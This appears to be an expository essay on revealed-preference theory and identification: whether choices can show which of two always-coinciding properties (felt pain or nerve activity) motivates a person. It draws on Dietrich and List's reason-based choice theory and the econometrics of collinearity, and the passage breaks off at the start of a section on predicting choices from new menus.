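# Identifying preferences from choices when properties coincide

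## What does it mean to ask which property a choice responds to?

Economists and decision theorists often infer what people want from what they choose. The best-known method is revealed-preference theory, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a person takes one thing when she could have had another, the theorist concludes that she prefers the thing she took. But the two things usually differ in several properties, and the choice alone does not show which property she cares about. When two properties always occur together, further choices may not show it either.

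A person touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away. Later, when a doctor has to clean the burn, she pays £40 for a local anaesthetic. Both acts spare her felt pain. They also prevent activity in the nerves that signal injury, because pulling away removes the heat that sets them off and the anaesthetic keeps them from carrying the signal. An observer could explain everything she has done by saying that she is avoiding the feeling, or by saying that she is avoiding the nerve activity. Nearly everyone would bet on the feeling, but they would be relying on other knowledge, such as what it is like to be burnt and how people talk about it, since her two acts fit both explanations equally well. The anaesthetic is the better example of a choice, because pulling a hand off a stove is largely a reflex. Clinicians know of cases in which the feeling occurs without the nerve activity, or the reverse,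 but the observer in this example has not yet seen one.

### The terms

A *world history* is a complete way things could go, including everything that happens to the person who chooses. In one history she buys the anaesthetic and feels no pain while the doctor works, and in another she keeps her money and feels pain. A *property* is a feature that a history or an option has or lacks, such as containing felt pain. Its *extension* is the set of histories or options that have it. Two properties *coincide* over a set of histories if every history in the set has both or neither. A history that has one without the other is a *separating case*.

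We need separate words for properties and extensions because different properties can share an extension. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give the example of "80% fat-free" and "20% fat", which describe the same foods, though shoppers may react differently to the two descriptions.

The options open to the person on one occasion form a *menu*. At the doctor's, the menu is paying for the anaesthetic or going without it. A *choice function* records what she chooses from each menu. A *utility function* assigns numbers to histories or options so that she chooses the option with the highest number. When she is unsure what will follow, she chooses the option with the highest expected number, the average weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is. Suppose that felt pain counts for −100 and each pound she spends for −1. Going without the anaesthetic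 then scores −100 and paying £40 for it scores −40, so she pays. Neither score would change if the −100 were attached to nerve activity instead of felt pain.

A nineteenth-century economist might have used the definition of utility to settle whether a person avoids the feeling of pain or the nerve activity that coincides with it. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, writers until the early twentieth century widely took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. On that definition, a person who maximises utility avoids the feeling, so there is nothing to find out. The textbook itself uses the word for whatever motivates the person, including moral commitments, cravings and motives she is unaware of. Her utility function could then in principle assign its numbers to nerve activity, odd as that would be, so we need evidence to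 show that it does not.

A *motivating property* is one that her choices respond to, rather than one that merely accompanies such a property. Saying that her choices respond to a property is a claim about how she would choose in cases she may never face. Suppose the feeling of pain were removed and everything else, including nerve activity, stayed the same. She would stop being willing to pay if her choice responds to felt pain, and would go on paying if it responds to nerve activity. This test requires a case where one property occurs without the other, and she has never met one.

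People can misidentify the property a choice responds to even in ordinary settings. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he ignores what is in the files and prefers whichever is on top. As long as the pile is alphabetical, A's file is on top, so the observer predicts his choice correctly despite the mistake. If the pile is turned over, he chooses B.

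Felt pain and nerve activity are also only two of the many properties a choice might respond to. The essay *Objects of revealed preference* lists what someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana might want: the apple, to leave the banana for a friend, the thing on the left, or an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the observer counts every such detail, no option ever appears on two menus, and the observer can learn nothing about choices on one occasion from choices on another. Economists usually avoid this problem by stipulating that people care only about bundles of goods, which the essay rejects because people care about much else. Its author reports knowing of no good solution. The stove case is still hard, but it is easier in one way, because somebody has already narrowed the candidates to two.

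### Why more observations of the same kind do not help

Suppose the observer knows only that she once paid £40. Avoiding whatever she is avoiding is then worth at least £40 to her, but it could be worth £50 or £5,000. This is an ordinary shortage of data, which the observer can fix by watching her at other prices. If she pays at £95 and refuses at £105, the figure is about £100, and a few more visits would narrow it further.

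No number of such visits shows whether the £100 is for the feeling or for the nerve activity. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. Data *identify* a feature of her preferences if that feature is the same under every hypothesis that fits the data. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, Lewbel (2018) asks whether unlimited data of the available type would be enough to determine the quantity of interest. This question comes before estimation, because if two answers would both fit unlimited data, a larger sample or a better statistical method cannot show which is right.

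Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same choices in every observed situation. The hypothesis that she avoids the feeling is observationally equivalent to the hypothesis that she avoids the nerve activity, and to countless mixtures of the two. For example, a person who would pay £50 to avoid each of them buys the anaesthetic at the same prices as one who would pay £100 to avoid the feeling alone. Lewbel lists the same problem in regression analysis, called perfect collinearity, among the common reasons identification fails. When one explanatory variable is an exact linear function of another, their separate coefficients cannot be estimated from the data.

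Some features of her preferences may still be identifiable. In the entry *identification* by Dufour and Hsiao (2008) in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a feature is identifiable if all observationally equivalent hypotheses give it the same value, even if they differ on other things. On every account not yet ruled out, she would pay about £100 to be rid of the feeling and the nerve activity together. So her choices identify the total, but not how it divides between the two. The total is enough for a clinic that sells one anaesthetic to set its price.

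### How far the coincidence reaches

Two properties can coincide in a few choices or in every possible situation, and what the observer should do next depends on how widely they coincide.

The two properties may coincide only in the choices observed so far. She has been to only one clinic, which stocks one anaesthetic. Another clinic across town may already sell a drug that removes the feeling but leaves the nerves firing. In that case, the problem is easy to resolve by observing what she chooses there.

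The two properties may instead coincide in every history that she could bring about. In that case, no clinic she can reach has a drug that separates them, so waiting won't help, and someone else, such as a pharmacologist or an experimenter, has to give her a new option. Lewbel makes a similar point about experiments. An investigator who chooses the temperature of an experiment learns how outcomes depend on temperature only for temperatures the apparatus can reach, which may not include a million degrees.

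Rubinstein and Salant give an example of a preference that choices cannot reveal in this way. Two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both prefer matching on *a* to matching on *b*, and prefer either to picking differently. One player's choices can show that she wants to match the other, but not that she prefers matching on *a* to matching on *b*, because she would have to control both picks to choose between those outcomes. She still has that preference, and it matters a good deal for judging whether one outcome of the game is better than the other.

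A coincidence might also hold in every history that the laws of nature allow. If physiology ruled out feeling without nerve activity and nerve activity without feeling, no drug or experiment could offer her one without the other. The only options left would be to ask her about imagined cases or to look at evidence other than choices. Rubinstein and Salant accept talk of preferences over purely hypothetical situations, such as what a person would like to do if he became emperor of Rome. On their view, a preference between histories that will never occur makes sense, though this doesn't settle how far to trust her answers.

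Finally, the properties may coincide in every possible history, including histories with different laws of nature. If feeling pain simply consisted in a certain kind of nerve activity, even an imagined case could not contain one without the other. It would then be unclear whether the two accounts of what she avoids still disagree about anything. Choice theorists treat such cases differently. Dietrich and List count "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as two properties, though they add that treating a property as just its extension is harmless in many applications. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does not distinguish between logically equivalent states of the world, so it cannot represent someone wanting one and not the other.

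If two properties coincide over a set of histories, they also coincide over every subset of it, but they may not coincide over a larger set. A thousand visits to the same clinic establish only that feeling and nerve activity coincide in those visits. An observer who concludes that nothing could separate the two has given up too early. But if her menus cannot contain a separating case, she will never find one by waiting for it to occur naturally.

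### Ends, means and signs

She avoids nerve activity because it hurts, so her choice responds to the pain rather than to the nerve activity itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates basic desires from derived ones. Someone may want a hammer because she wants to hang a picture and believes the hammer will help her do that. The wish to be free of pain is typically basic, as when a person with a headache simply wants it gone.

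A derived desire depends on a belief, and the rule that the textbook takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey shows how. The utility of a state is the average of the utilities of the ways in which it could come about, weighted by the person's *credence* in each, meaning the probability she assigns to it, given that the state obtains. Let the feeling be all she minds, at −100. Then

utility of nerve activity = −100 × (her credence that it hurts, given that it occurs).

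If she is certain that nerve activity always hurts, she puts it at −100, the same as the feeling, and looks just like someone who minds nerve activity in itself. If she then learns of a drug that makes it hurt only one time in five, she puts it at −20 for a patient who has taken the drug. Someone who minded the nerve activity in itself would still put it at −100 for that patient.

Nerve activity causes the pain here, so stopping it stops the pain. Other things are only signs of pain, such as a monitor that beeps whenever the nerves fire. Before the doctor starts, the patient would be glad to hear that the monitor is going to stay silent, because silence indicates a painless hour. But she would pay nothing to have someone mute it, since that wouldn't reduce her pain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the reverse case in its chapter on how utilities combine. A flat-hunter would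 love to have 200 square metres, but she might still be sorry to learn that she is going to rent a flat of that size, because the size suggests a high rent and a bad location.

Mixing these up also leads to double counting. The same chapter warns against listing a good location, a short commute and a later alarm clock as three separate advantages of a flat, since somebody who has counted the location has already counted the other two. An adviser who listed felt pain and nerve activity as two drawbacks of £100 each would expect our patient to pay up to £200 for the anaesthetic, but she will pay only up to about £100.

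Asking which property a choice responds to means asking what the chooser cares about as an end. Suppose someone avoids both felt pain and the nerve activity that accompanies it. If she would stop minding the nerve activity once it stopped hurting, then felt pain is what motivates her, however carefully she avoids the nerve activity.

### What hangs on the answer

For some purposes, it matters very little which property a choice responds to. Dietrich and List point out that as long as a person faces the same menus again, we can predict her next choice from her past choices without any theory of what lies behind them. But different explanations of the same past choices can give different predictions for menus she has not faced.

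Suppose the drug that removes only the feeling comes on the market at £30.

| Option | Felt pain | Nerve activity | Fee | Utility if she minds only the feeling | Utility if she minds only the nerve activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go without | yes | yes | none | −100 | −100 |
| Local anaesthetic | no | no | £40 | −40 | −40 |
| New drug | no | yes | £30 | −30 | −130 |

If she minds the feeling, she will switch to the new drug and save £10. If she minds the nerve activity, she will keep buying the anaesthetic, and when the clinic has run out of it, she will choose no treatment rather than pay for the drug. Her past visits fit both predictions equally well.

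The accounts can also differ on what would be good for her. Suppose a health service can afford to stock only one of the two products. If she benefits from getting what she wants, then on one account the new drug gives her exactly that, and on the other it does no more for her than no treatment would and leaves her £30 poorer. For this reason, Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists who judge policies by people's well-being need more than a description of behaviour. They give the extreme example of a man who, through some fault in how he decides, consistently picks what makes him least happy. His choices are orderly, but a planner who inferred his welfare from them would rank his options in reverse.

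Some people will not accept that her motives settle what is good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that few people defend the view that well-being consists in satisfying one's preferences, whatever they are. Someone who thinks felt pain is bad for people regardless of what they want would stock the new drug whichever property motivates her, and would need to know which one does only to judge whether she will take it.

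## Why can observed choices not separate properties that always occur together?

The patient's past choices fit both accounts of what she avoids because they depend only on the sum of two weights. Let *a* be the disutility of felt pain and *b* the disutility of nerve activity, both measured in pounds, and suppose for now that the two simply add up. Write P = 1 for an option that contains felt pain and P = 0 for one that doesn't, and define N in the same way for nerve activity. Then

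utility of an option = −aP − bN − fee.

In every option the observer has seen, N equals P. Putting P in place of N gives

utility of an observed option = −(a + b)P − fee.

Any other pair of weights with the same sum gives each observed option the same utility as the original pair does, so it predicts the same choice from every menu of such options. This holds however many menus she faced and however widely the fees varied, as long as N equals P in every observed option.

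To show that data fail to identify a quantity, Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, find two possibilities that would produce the same observable data but have different values of the quantity. A patient with weights of 100 and 0 and a patient with weights of 0 and 100 are such a pair.

Basse and Bojinov use the term *identification region* for the set of all values that fit the data. Our patient would pay up to £100 to be rid of both properties, so her region is the line a + b = 100. The possible values of *b* depend on which weights the observer allows. If weights can be negative, *b* could be any number. For example, someone who would pay £150 to avoid the pain and £50 to keep the nerve activity would also pay up to £100 to be rid of both. If the observer assumes that she likes neither property, *b* must lie between 0 and 100.

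### Unlimited data, lotteries and crowds

On every further visit to the same clinic, N equals P in each of her options, so the competing hypotheses make the same prediction. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them made it more probable, so an observer who starts out thinking that she is nine times as likely to be avoiding the feeling as the nerve activity should still think so after a million visits. Her mistakes don't separate the hypotheses either. If she sometimes picks the worse option, and does so more often when the two are close, her errors may show how large a + b is, but they depend on the same utilities as her other choices.

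Economists often use lotteries to find out how strongly people prefer one thing to another, so it is natural to hope that lotteries would help here. Suppose the anaesthetic works only half the time. Its expected utility is then −½(a + b) − fee, which again contains only the sum. More generally, if a lottery leads to histories h₁, h₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected utility = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

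Two utility functions that agree on every one of these histories agree on every such average. The result also holds for people who don't maximise expected utility, for instance because they give too much weight to small probabilities, as long as they judge a lottery only by the probabilities and utilities of its outcomes. (If the observer doesn't know what probabilities she has in mind, he has one more unknown to deal with.)

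Watching many patients does not help. If some mind the feeling and others mind the nerve activity, the two groups leave identical records, so the clinic cannot tell how large each group is. Chambers and Turansick (2025) state the general condition in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*. Given a list of preferences that people might have, choice frequencies identify how many people have each preference if and only if the choice records of those preferences are linearly independent, meaning that no record is a weighted sum of the others. Two identical records fail this condition because each is a weighted sum of the other, with a weight of one.

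Combining people's choices can also obscure preferences that each person's choices would reveal. In *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, Caradonna and Turansick (2026) describe voters choosing among four transport policies, all of whom prefer both rail and buses to congestion charges and bike lanes. Five eighths prefer rail to buses, and five eighths prefer bike lanes to congestion charges. The share with both preferences could be anything from a quarter to five eighths. Even vote shares from every possible menu would not narrow this range, because they don't show whether the same people are in both groups. Following each voter from one menu to the next would settle the question, whereas the observer at the clinic has followed the same patient all along and still cannot tell.

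### Two treatments at £40

Suppose the clinic now offers a £40 treatment that stops the nerve activity but leaves the pain. If her only alternative is to go without, she accepts it only if *b* is more than 40. If the £40 treatment instead stops the pain but leaves the nerve activity, she accepts it only if *a* is more than 40. We can't predict either decision from her past choices.

If the weights add up, though, we can predict from her past choices that she will accept at least one of the treatments. If she refused both, neither weight could exceed £40, so the total could not exceed £80, but we know it is £100. The same reasoning works at any price below £50. At £60 she might refuse both, for example if each weight is £50.

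But the weight she gives to both properties together may not be the sum of the weights she gives to each. She might mind only the combination, perhaps because she can tolerate pain when no nerve activity signals an injury. Or she might mind either property alone as much as both together. A utility function has to assign a number to each of four kinds of history: those with neither property, both, pain alone, and nerve activity alone. Her past choices fix the gap between neither and both at £100 but don't constrain the other two numbers.

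| What she minds | Would pay to stop only the pain | Would pay to stop only the activity | Pain-stopping treatment at £40 | Activity-stopping treatment at £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | £100 | £0 | accepts | refuses |
| Nerve activity | £0 | £100 | refuses | accepts |
| Each of them, at £50 | £50 | £50 | accepts | accepts |
| The two occurring together | £100 | £100 | accepts | accepts |
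| At least one of them occurring | £0 | £0 | refuses | refuses |

All five patients would pay up to £100 for the ordinary anaesthetic, but together they give every possible pair of answers to the two new offers. So even the prediction that she will accept one of the two depends on an assumption about how the properties combine, and she has never faced an option that could test it. Any theory that explains choices by the properties of the options depends on a similarly untested assumption.

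### Only differences within a menu count

A choice from a menu depends on how the options compare, so a property they all share has no effect on it. Koppelman and Bhat (2006) illustrate this in *Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, a manual for transport planners, with a commuter who can drive alone, share a ride or take public transport. In the standard model of such choices, utilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3 give the three options probabilities of about 69%, 25% and 6%. Adding 1 to all three utilities does not change these probabilities.

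The commuter's income is the same however she travels, so the planner can estimate how a higher income changes the utility of driving relative to public transport, but not its effect on the utility of each. Koppelman and Bhat therefore set the effect to zero for one mode and measure the effects for the others relative to it. The choice of baseline mode is arbitrary. In their example, the weights look quite different depending on whether public transport or driving alone is the baseline, but the predicted probabilities are identical.

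Suppose every treatment at a clinic involves twenty minutes in a freezing waiting room. A patient may hate the waiting room, but her choices among treatments will never show it. To find out, an observer would have to see her choose between going to the clinic and staying at home.

For the same reason, the observer may learn nothing from a case in her history where one property occurs without the other. Suppose that on some days she arrives with a headache unrelated to the nerves in her burnt hand, and the burn hurts as much as it would without the headache. When she buys the anaesthetic on such a day, she still feels pain from the headache while the nerves in her hand are inactive. But she has the headache whichever option she takes, so the options still differ in both the pain of the burn and the nerve activity, and she still pays up to £100.

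The observer needs a menu on which the options differ in one property but not the other. The same drug can therefore give different information depending on the alternative. Take a drug that stops the pain but leaves the nerve activity. If the alternative is no drug, the options differ only in pain, and the most the patient would pay for the drug is *a*. If the alternative is the ordinary anaesthetic, both options are painless and only the drug leaves the nerve activity, so the most she would pay to have the anaesthetic instead is *b*.

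### When the properties almost always occur together

Suppose the observer learns roughly how much the patient would pay to avoid each of many episodes, and runs a regression to estimate how much of that amount is due to pain and how much to nerve activity. If pain and nerve activity always occur together, the regression has no unique answer, because the two are perfectly collinear, which is the extreme case of a well-known statistical problem.

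A computer may still print a separate number for each property. On his econometrics blog, Giles (2014) uses a standard technique, the Moore–Penrose inverse, to get a value for every coefficient in such a regression, and warns that these values are not estimates of the coefficients. Among the solutions that fit equally well, the technique picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For our patient it would report £50 for pain and £50 for nerve activity. This equal split results from the technique's selection rule and is not evidence that she minds them equally. Dropping nerve activity from the regression would not solve the problem, since the whole £100 would then go to pain.

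Near-coincidence is less hopeless. As Sundberg (2002), in *Collinearity*, explains, the estimated coefficients then exist but are unstable. The usual measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor, which StatLect, an online statistics textbook, defines as the actual variance of an estimated coefficient divided by the variance it would have if its variable were uncorrelated with the others. With two variables whose correlation is r,

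variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²).

The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error in an estimate, grows with the square root of this factor.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 22 |
| 1 | no estimate | no estimate |

The lecture notes *Collinearity and Model Selection* point out that precision does not halve until the correlation approaches 0.9, so moderate correlations do little harm. At 0.99, the observer needs about fifty times as many episodes to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated properties. At exactly 1, the variance formula divides by zero, and no number of episodes is enough. The total a + b, however, is easier to estimate when the properties are highly correlated. At 0.99, the variance of its estimate is about half what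 it would be with uncorrelated properties, because nearly every episode contains both properties or neither.

If pain and nerve activity each occur in half the episodes and their correlation is 0.99, one episode in 200 contains one without the other. Only these episodes provide information about how the total divides between *a* and *b*. A record of 20,000 episodes would contain about a hundred of them. An experimenter who could produce a hundred such episodes, half with only pain and half with only nerve activity, would learn as much about the difference between *a* and *b* as from the whole record.

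Rare cases that seem to separate the properties can also be recording errors. Suppose pain and nerve activity always occur together, but the machine monitoring her nerves gives a wrong reading once in every 200 episodes, while her reports of pain are always right. When the machine misses nerve activity, the record shows pain alone, and she would pay £100 to avoid the episode. When it gives a false alarm, the record shows nerve activity alone, and she would pay nothing. The regression will therefore assign £100 to pain and nothing to nerve activity, whichever she minds, just because the observer measured pain more accurately. More data would only make him more confident in this result.

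### What one separating case adds

Suppose she refuses the £40 treatment that stops the nerve activity and leaves the pain. If the weights add up, *b* is at most 40 and *a* is at least 60, so this one refusal rules out three fifths of the possible values of *b*. Offering the treatment at lower prices would narrow the range further. If the most she would pay for it is £15, then *b* is 15 and, by subtraction, *a* is 85. The observer can now predict that she would pay up to £85 for a treatment that stops only the pain, even though nobody has ever offered her one.

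The subtraction works only if the values of stopping the two properties are additive. The observer has measured the value of stopping the nerve activity while the pain continues, but stopping it when there is no pain might be worth more or less. If the patient would pay nothing to stop only the nerve activity, she might mind only the pain, or she might mind having either property but find having both no worse than having one. She would pay £100 to stop the pain alone in the first case and nothing in the second.

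Philosophers have long worried about the same step in arguments about value. According to *The Significance of Value Additivity*, G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife and fork are very useful together, but either alone is of limited use. Ethicists often compare two cases that differ in a single factor and draw a general conclusion about how much that factor matters. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls these contrast arguments. The comparison may be sound for those two cases and still mislead about a third in which the other factors are different.

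Lotteries become useful at this point, because they can test additivity once both kinds of separating case are available. Offer her a choice between two gambles:

- an even chance of having both pain and nerve activity or having neither;
- an even chance of having pain alone or having nerve activity alone.

Each gamble gives her a 50% chance of pain and a 50% chance of nerve activity. If she maximises expected utility and the weights of the two properties are additive, both gambles are worth −£50 to her and she will be indifferent, however the £100 is divided between the properties. If she minds only the combination, she will prefer the second gamble, which can never produce it. If she minds having at least one of them, she will prefer the first, which gives her a 50% chance of avoiding both. Indifference would support the subtraction, but it would not show which property she minds more.

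Her preferences also have to stay the same between the old choices and the new one. The £100 comes from earlier visits. If she has since become more sensitive and would now pay £130 for the ordinary anaesthetic, a *b* of 15 makes *a* 115. If the observer subtracts 15 from the old total of £100, he will get 85, which is £30 too low. He can guard against this by offering her the ordinary anaesthetic again at about the same time as the new treatment.

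The new treatment must also match the old one in every other respect she cares about. If it involves a larger needle, the £15 is the value of stopping the nerve activity minus whatever she would pay to avoid the needle. If it also dulls the pain slightly, some of the £15 is for the pain relief. In either case, the new treatment changes nerve activity together with something else she cares about, and the observer needs another menu to separate the two.

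## What do revealed-preference methods recover about the properties people care about?

Consistent choices reveal how a person ranks her options. To learn which properties the ranking depends on, an observer also needs a list of candidate properties, and options that combine those properties in different ways.

### From choices to a ranking

The best-known consistency condition is the weak axiom, which goes back to Samuelson. Leaving ties aside, if someone who satisfies it takes an apple when she could have had a banana, she will not take a banana on another day when she could have had an apple. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) states the standard result that if her choices from every possible menu satisfy the axiom, there is a complete ranking of the options, without cycles, and she always takes the highest-ranked option available.

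In 1971 the economist Marcel Richter published a condition that also works when the observer has seen only some of the menus. Suppose a menu includes an apple and, for each other fruit on it, a person has at some time chosen an apple when she could have had that fruit. Then an apple must be among the things she would choose from this menu. Some preference relation explains her choices if and only if they satisfy this condition for every option and menu. In an example from Dietrich and List, a person's choices fail the condition because she picks an apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, but then picks the banana when only the apple and the banana are left.

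Real records are short, so the ranking they yield usually has gaps. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, point out that a finite record of purchases leaves many bundles of goods uncompared, even if the economist assumes that people prefer more to less and like mixtures at least as well as extremes. To fill the gaps, the economist would need to see purchases from a rich enough range of budgets.

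Even a complete ranking would not explain why someone prefers one option to another. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a red triangle, which one person may think of as a triangle and another as a red object. If both choose it over a blue circle, the observer records the same preference for each. They may well choose differently between a red circle and a blue triangle, but if they can only choose between red triangles and blue circles, their choices will always match. As Rubinstein and Salant put it, the standard method recovers a preference over objects as the observer perceives them, and the chooser may perceive them differently.

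### Options as bundles of properties

Dietrich and List built their theory to deal with this problem. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they proposed that a person's preferences depend on her motivating reasons and on how she weighs combinations of them, and their later theory applies this idea to choices.

The observer starts with a list of properties that might matter and describes each option by the listed properties it has. In any given context, the person cares about only some of them, which Dietrich and List call the *motivationally salient* properties. A context is a menu, possibly together with circumstances such as background music. If P(x, K) is the set of listed properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) is the set of properties salient in that context, then

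option x as she perceives it = the properties in both P(x, K) and M(K).

Two options that differ only in properties the chooser ignores look the same to her. She has a preference relation over bundles of properties and chooses an option whose perceived bundle ranks highest. To explain her choices, the observer has to say which properties are salient in each context and how she ranks the bundles. He may suppose that she cares about different things in two contexts only if there is a listed difference between the contexts themselves.

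The listed properties can concern the whole menu as well as the option. Schenone cites Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who chooses chicken over steak tartare, but switches to the steak when frogs' legs are also available because she takes them as a sign of a good restaurant. No single ranking of the dishes explains both choices, but they make sense if "served in a good restaurant" is one of the properties she cares about.

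In an example from Dietrich and List, Polite Pauline chooses fruit from a basket at a dinner party. The properties salient to her are a fruit's size and whether taking it is polite, meaning that it isn't the last of its kind. She ranks every polite choice above every impolite one, and larger fruit above smaller within each group. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she perceives each apple as "small, polite" and the banana as "big", so she takes an apple. Bon-vivant Bonnie, who cares only about size, takes the banana.

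An observer who thought Pauline cared only about size could discover his mistake by adding another big banana to the basket. The basket still offers the same sizes, small and big, but taking a banana is now polite, so Pauline switches to a banana. Size and politeness don't coincide across baskets, so her choices can show that she cares about more than size.

Dietrich and List work out exactly which choices a given list of properties can explain. Two of their conditions are enough.

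- **Axiom 1.** If two options on the same menu have all the same listed properties, she chooses both or neither. (Choosing both means that they tie.)
- **Axiom 3.** Say that one bundle is revealed weakly preferred to another if she has chosen it in some context where the other was available. If a bundle is available and is revealed weakly preferred to every bundle available in that context, she chooses it there.

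Axiom 3 is Richter's condition applied to bundles of properties instead of options. Pauline's choices violate it if the list contains only sizes, because she picks "small" over "big" from one basket and "big" over "small" from another. Her choices can be explained in terms of the listed properties if and only if they satisfy both axioms (Theorem 1 of the paper).

Suppose the observer's list contains only fees, and the clinic offers a free dose to the patient who would pay up to £100 for an anaesthetic. If she accepts, her choice violates Axiom 1, because going without is also free and she has treated the two options differently. So something other than the fee must matter to her. The observer can repair the explanation by adding felt pain to the list, since the dose removes it, but adding nerve activity instead works equally well. With either addition, her whole record satisfies both axioms.

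### Who decides what goes on the list?

The theorem is relative to a list of properties that the analyst draws up, so a natural objection is that the explanation is arbitrary. With a long enough list, the analyst can explain any choices. Dietrich and List show this by allowing properties of the form "is option x in context K", each of which belongs to one option in one context. Any pattern of choices can then be explained by saying that the person prefers one option in that context to another option in the same context, and the axioms exclude nothing. A list that is too short, however, will leave out properties the person cares about.

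Dietrich and List reply that the classical theory rests on the same sort of assumption. Before economists can call someone's choices inconsistent, they must decide what counts as the same option on two occasions. If every difference of occasion makes for a different option, no option appears on two menus, and some preference relation will fit any choices. Dietrich and List compare this to the nineteenth-century astronomers who noticed that Mercury strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Some kept the theory by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling Mercury off course. Testing Newton's theory also meant testing assumptions about which planets exist. Likewise, any test of a theory of choice also tests assumptions about options or properties.

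The reply succeeds against a critic who thinks the classical theory avoids such assumptions, but it doesn't show that any particular list is right. Dietrich and List suggest choosing the properties much as a statistician chooses variables for a regression, including many but leaving out any that couldn't plausibly matter, such as whether a yoghurt label has an even number of letters. When the analyst leaves out something that does matter, later choices often show the omission, as the second banana does for Pauline. But if he lists felt pain and leaves out nerve activity, his explanation will fit every choice the patient makes as long as the two coincide. He will conclude that she minds the feeling, and he may well be right, but he assumed it when he wrote the list.

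### A test for whether a property matters

Putting both properties on the list avoids assuming the answer, and the observer can then ask which of them makes a difference to her choices. Dietrich and List define a test for this. They call a property *revealed motivationally salient* if adding it to one of two bundles, or removing it from one, changes whether she chooses a given side of the comparison. More exactly, there must be bundles S, T, S′ and T′ such that

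- S′ and T′ are the same as S and T, except that one of them has gained or lost the property;
- she chooses S when only S and T are available; and
- she does not choose S′ when only S′ and T′ are available.

The contexts being compared must also have the same context properties. In Dietrich and List's example, a person's choice of moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is no evidence of whether she cares about ultraviolet protection on a sunny day.

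The test works for fees. Suppose S and T are both painless treatments that cost £40, so a patient is indifferent between them. If T becomes free, she chooses only T, so the fee matters to her.

To apply the test to felt pain, the observer would have to start from a bundle such as "felt pain and nerve activity" and remove only the pain. That would leave nerve activity without pain, an option she has never faced. She has also never faced the option left by removing only the nerve activity. So the definition counts neither property as revealed motivationally salient, although she regularly pays £95 to be rid of both.

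This conclusion about what she cares about would be absurd, and Dietrich and List do not endorse it. They intend the test only for a *diverse* set of contexts. In a diverse set, if a context offers two bundles, then for any properties of the options, there is also a context that offers just those two bundles with those properties removed from both. If one context offers the untreated burn, a diverse set must also include a context with an option that has the nerve activity but not the pain. When the properties coincide, no such option exists, so the set is not diverse.

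Dietrich and List acknowledge that diversity is a real restriction and describe a case where it is logically impossible. Suppose the list includes both the option property "expensive" and the context property "offers only expensive options". A context with the second property cannot contain an option that lacks the first. In the clinic, by contrast, diversity may fail just because nobody has yet sold the right drug.

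The observer can still apply the test if he treats the two properties as one, "felt pain together with nerve activity". Removing it turns the untreated burn into a free, painless treatment, which she prefers. So the combination matters to her, as the observer already knew from the £100 total.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Dietrich and List expect that several explanations will often fit the same choices, and they offer criteria for selecting among them. As far as possible, the observer should treat a property as salient only if it observably affects what the person chooses, and should derive the person's ranking of bundles systematically from their behaviour. The observer may also use evidence other than choices, such as verbal reports and neurophysiological data, and may prefer the more parsimonious explanation, with fewer salient properties, fewer changes in salience between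 contexts, and a ranking that covers fewer bundles.

If the observer strictly required an observable difference, he would have to exclude both felt pain and nerve activity, since neither has ever varied without the other. He would then have nothing to explain why she pays for the anaesthetic. He has to keep at least one of them, but the requirement gives him no basis for choosing which.

Favouring the simpler account doesn't show which property matters either. The salient properties are felt pain and the fee on one account, and nerve activity and the fee on the other. Both accounts have two salient properties, which stay the same on every visit, and their rankings of bundles are identical once the observer swaps the name of one property for the other. The accounts are therefore equally simple, however he weighs the different kinds of simplicity. He could make the pain account look simpler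 by listing nerve activity as a thousand properties, one for each nerve fibre, but the difference would come from how he wrote the list.

Parsimony counts against the hypothesis that she minds both properties separately, because one salient property would be enough to explain her choices. But if she does mind each of them at £50, an observer who follows the criterion will be wrong about her, and he could not discover the error from her choices so far.

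Another ambiguity remains even when the observer has seen her choose from every possible menu. Dietrich and List call two explanations behaviourally equivalent if they yield the same choice from every menu, and they prove in Proposition 3 that every explanation is behaviourally equivalent to one in which the same properties are salient in every context. Their character Chocoholic Coco takes a fruit at random unless the basket contains something covered in chocolate, in which case the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest fruit. The obvious explanation is that he starts to care about size when he smells chocolate. A behaviourally equivalent explanation is that he always cares about both a fruit's size and whether there is chocolate in the basket, but ranks larger fruit higher only when there is.

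Parsimony gives a reason to choose between the two explanations of Coco, but not between the accounts of the patient, since neither of those is longer than the other. The second explanation of Coco keeps the salient properties the same everywhere, so it has to include every property he ever cares about, along with the presence of chocolate. It therefore attributes more concerns to him at any one time, which Dietrich and List regard as less plausible psychologically. It has the advantage of never changing, and they admit that parsimony and constancy can conflict.

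### Predicting choices from new menus

An observer can use an ordinary ranking to predict a choice from a new menu only if the ranking already covers the options on it. Properties can help predict choices involving other options, because a new option may combine familiar properties in a new way. Dietrich and List describe three ways of using properties for this. Each covers more new cases than the one before but needs a stronger assumption.

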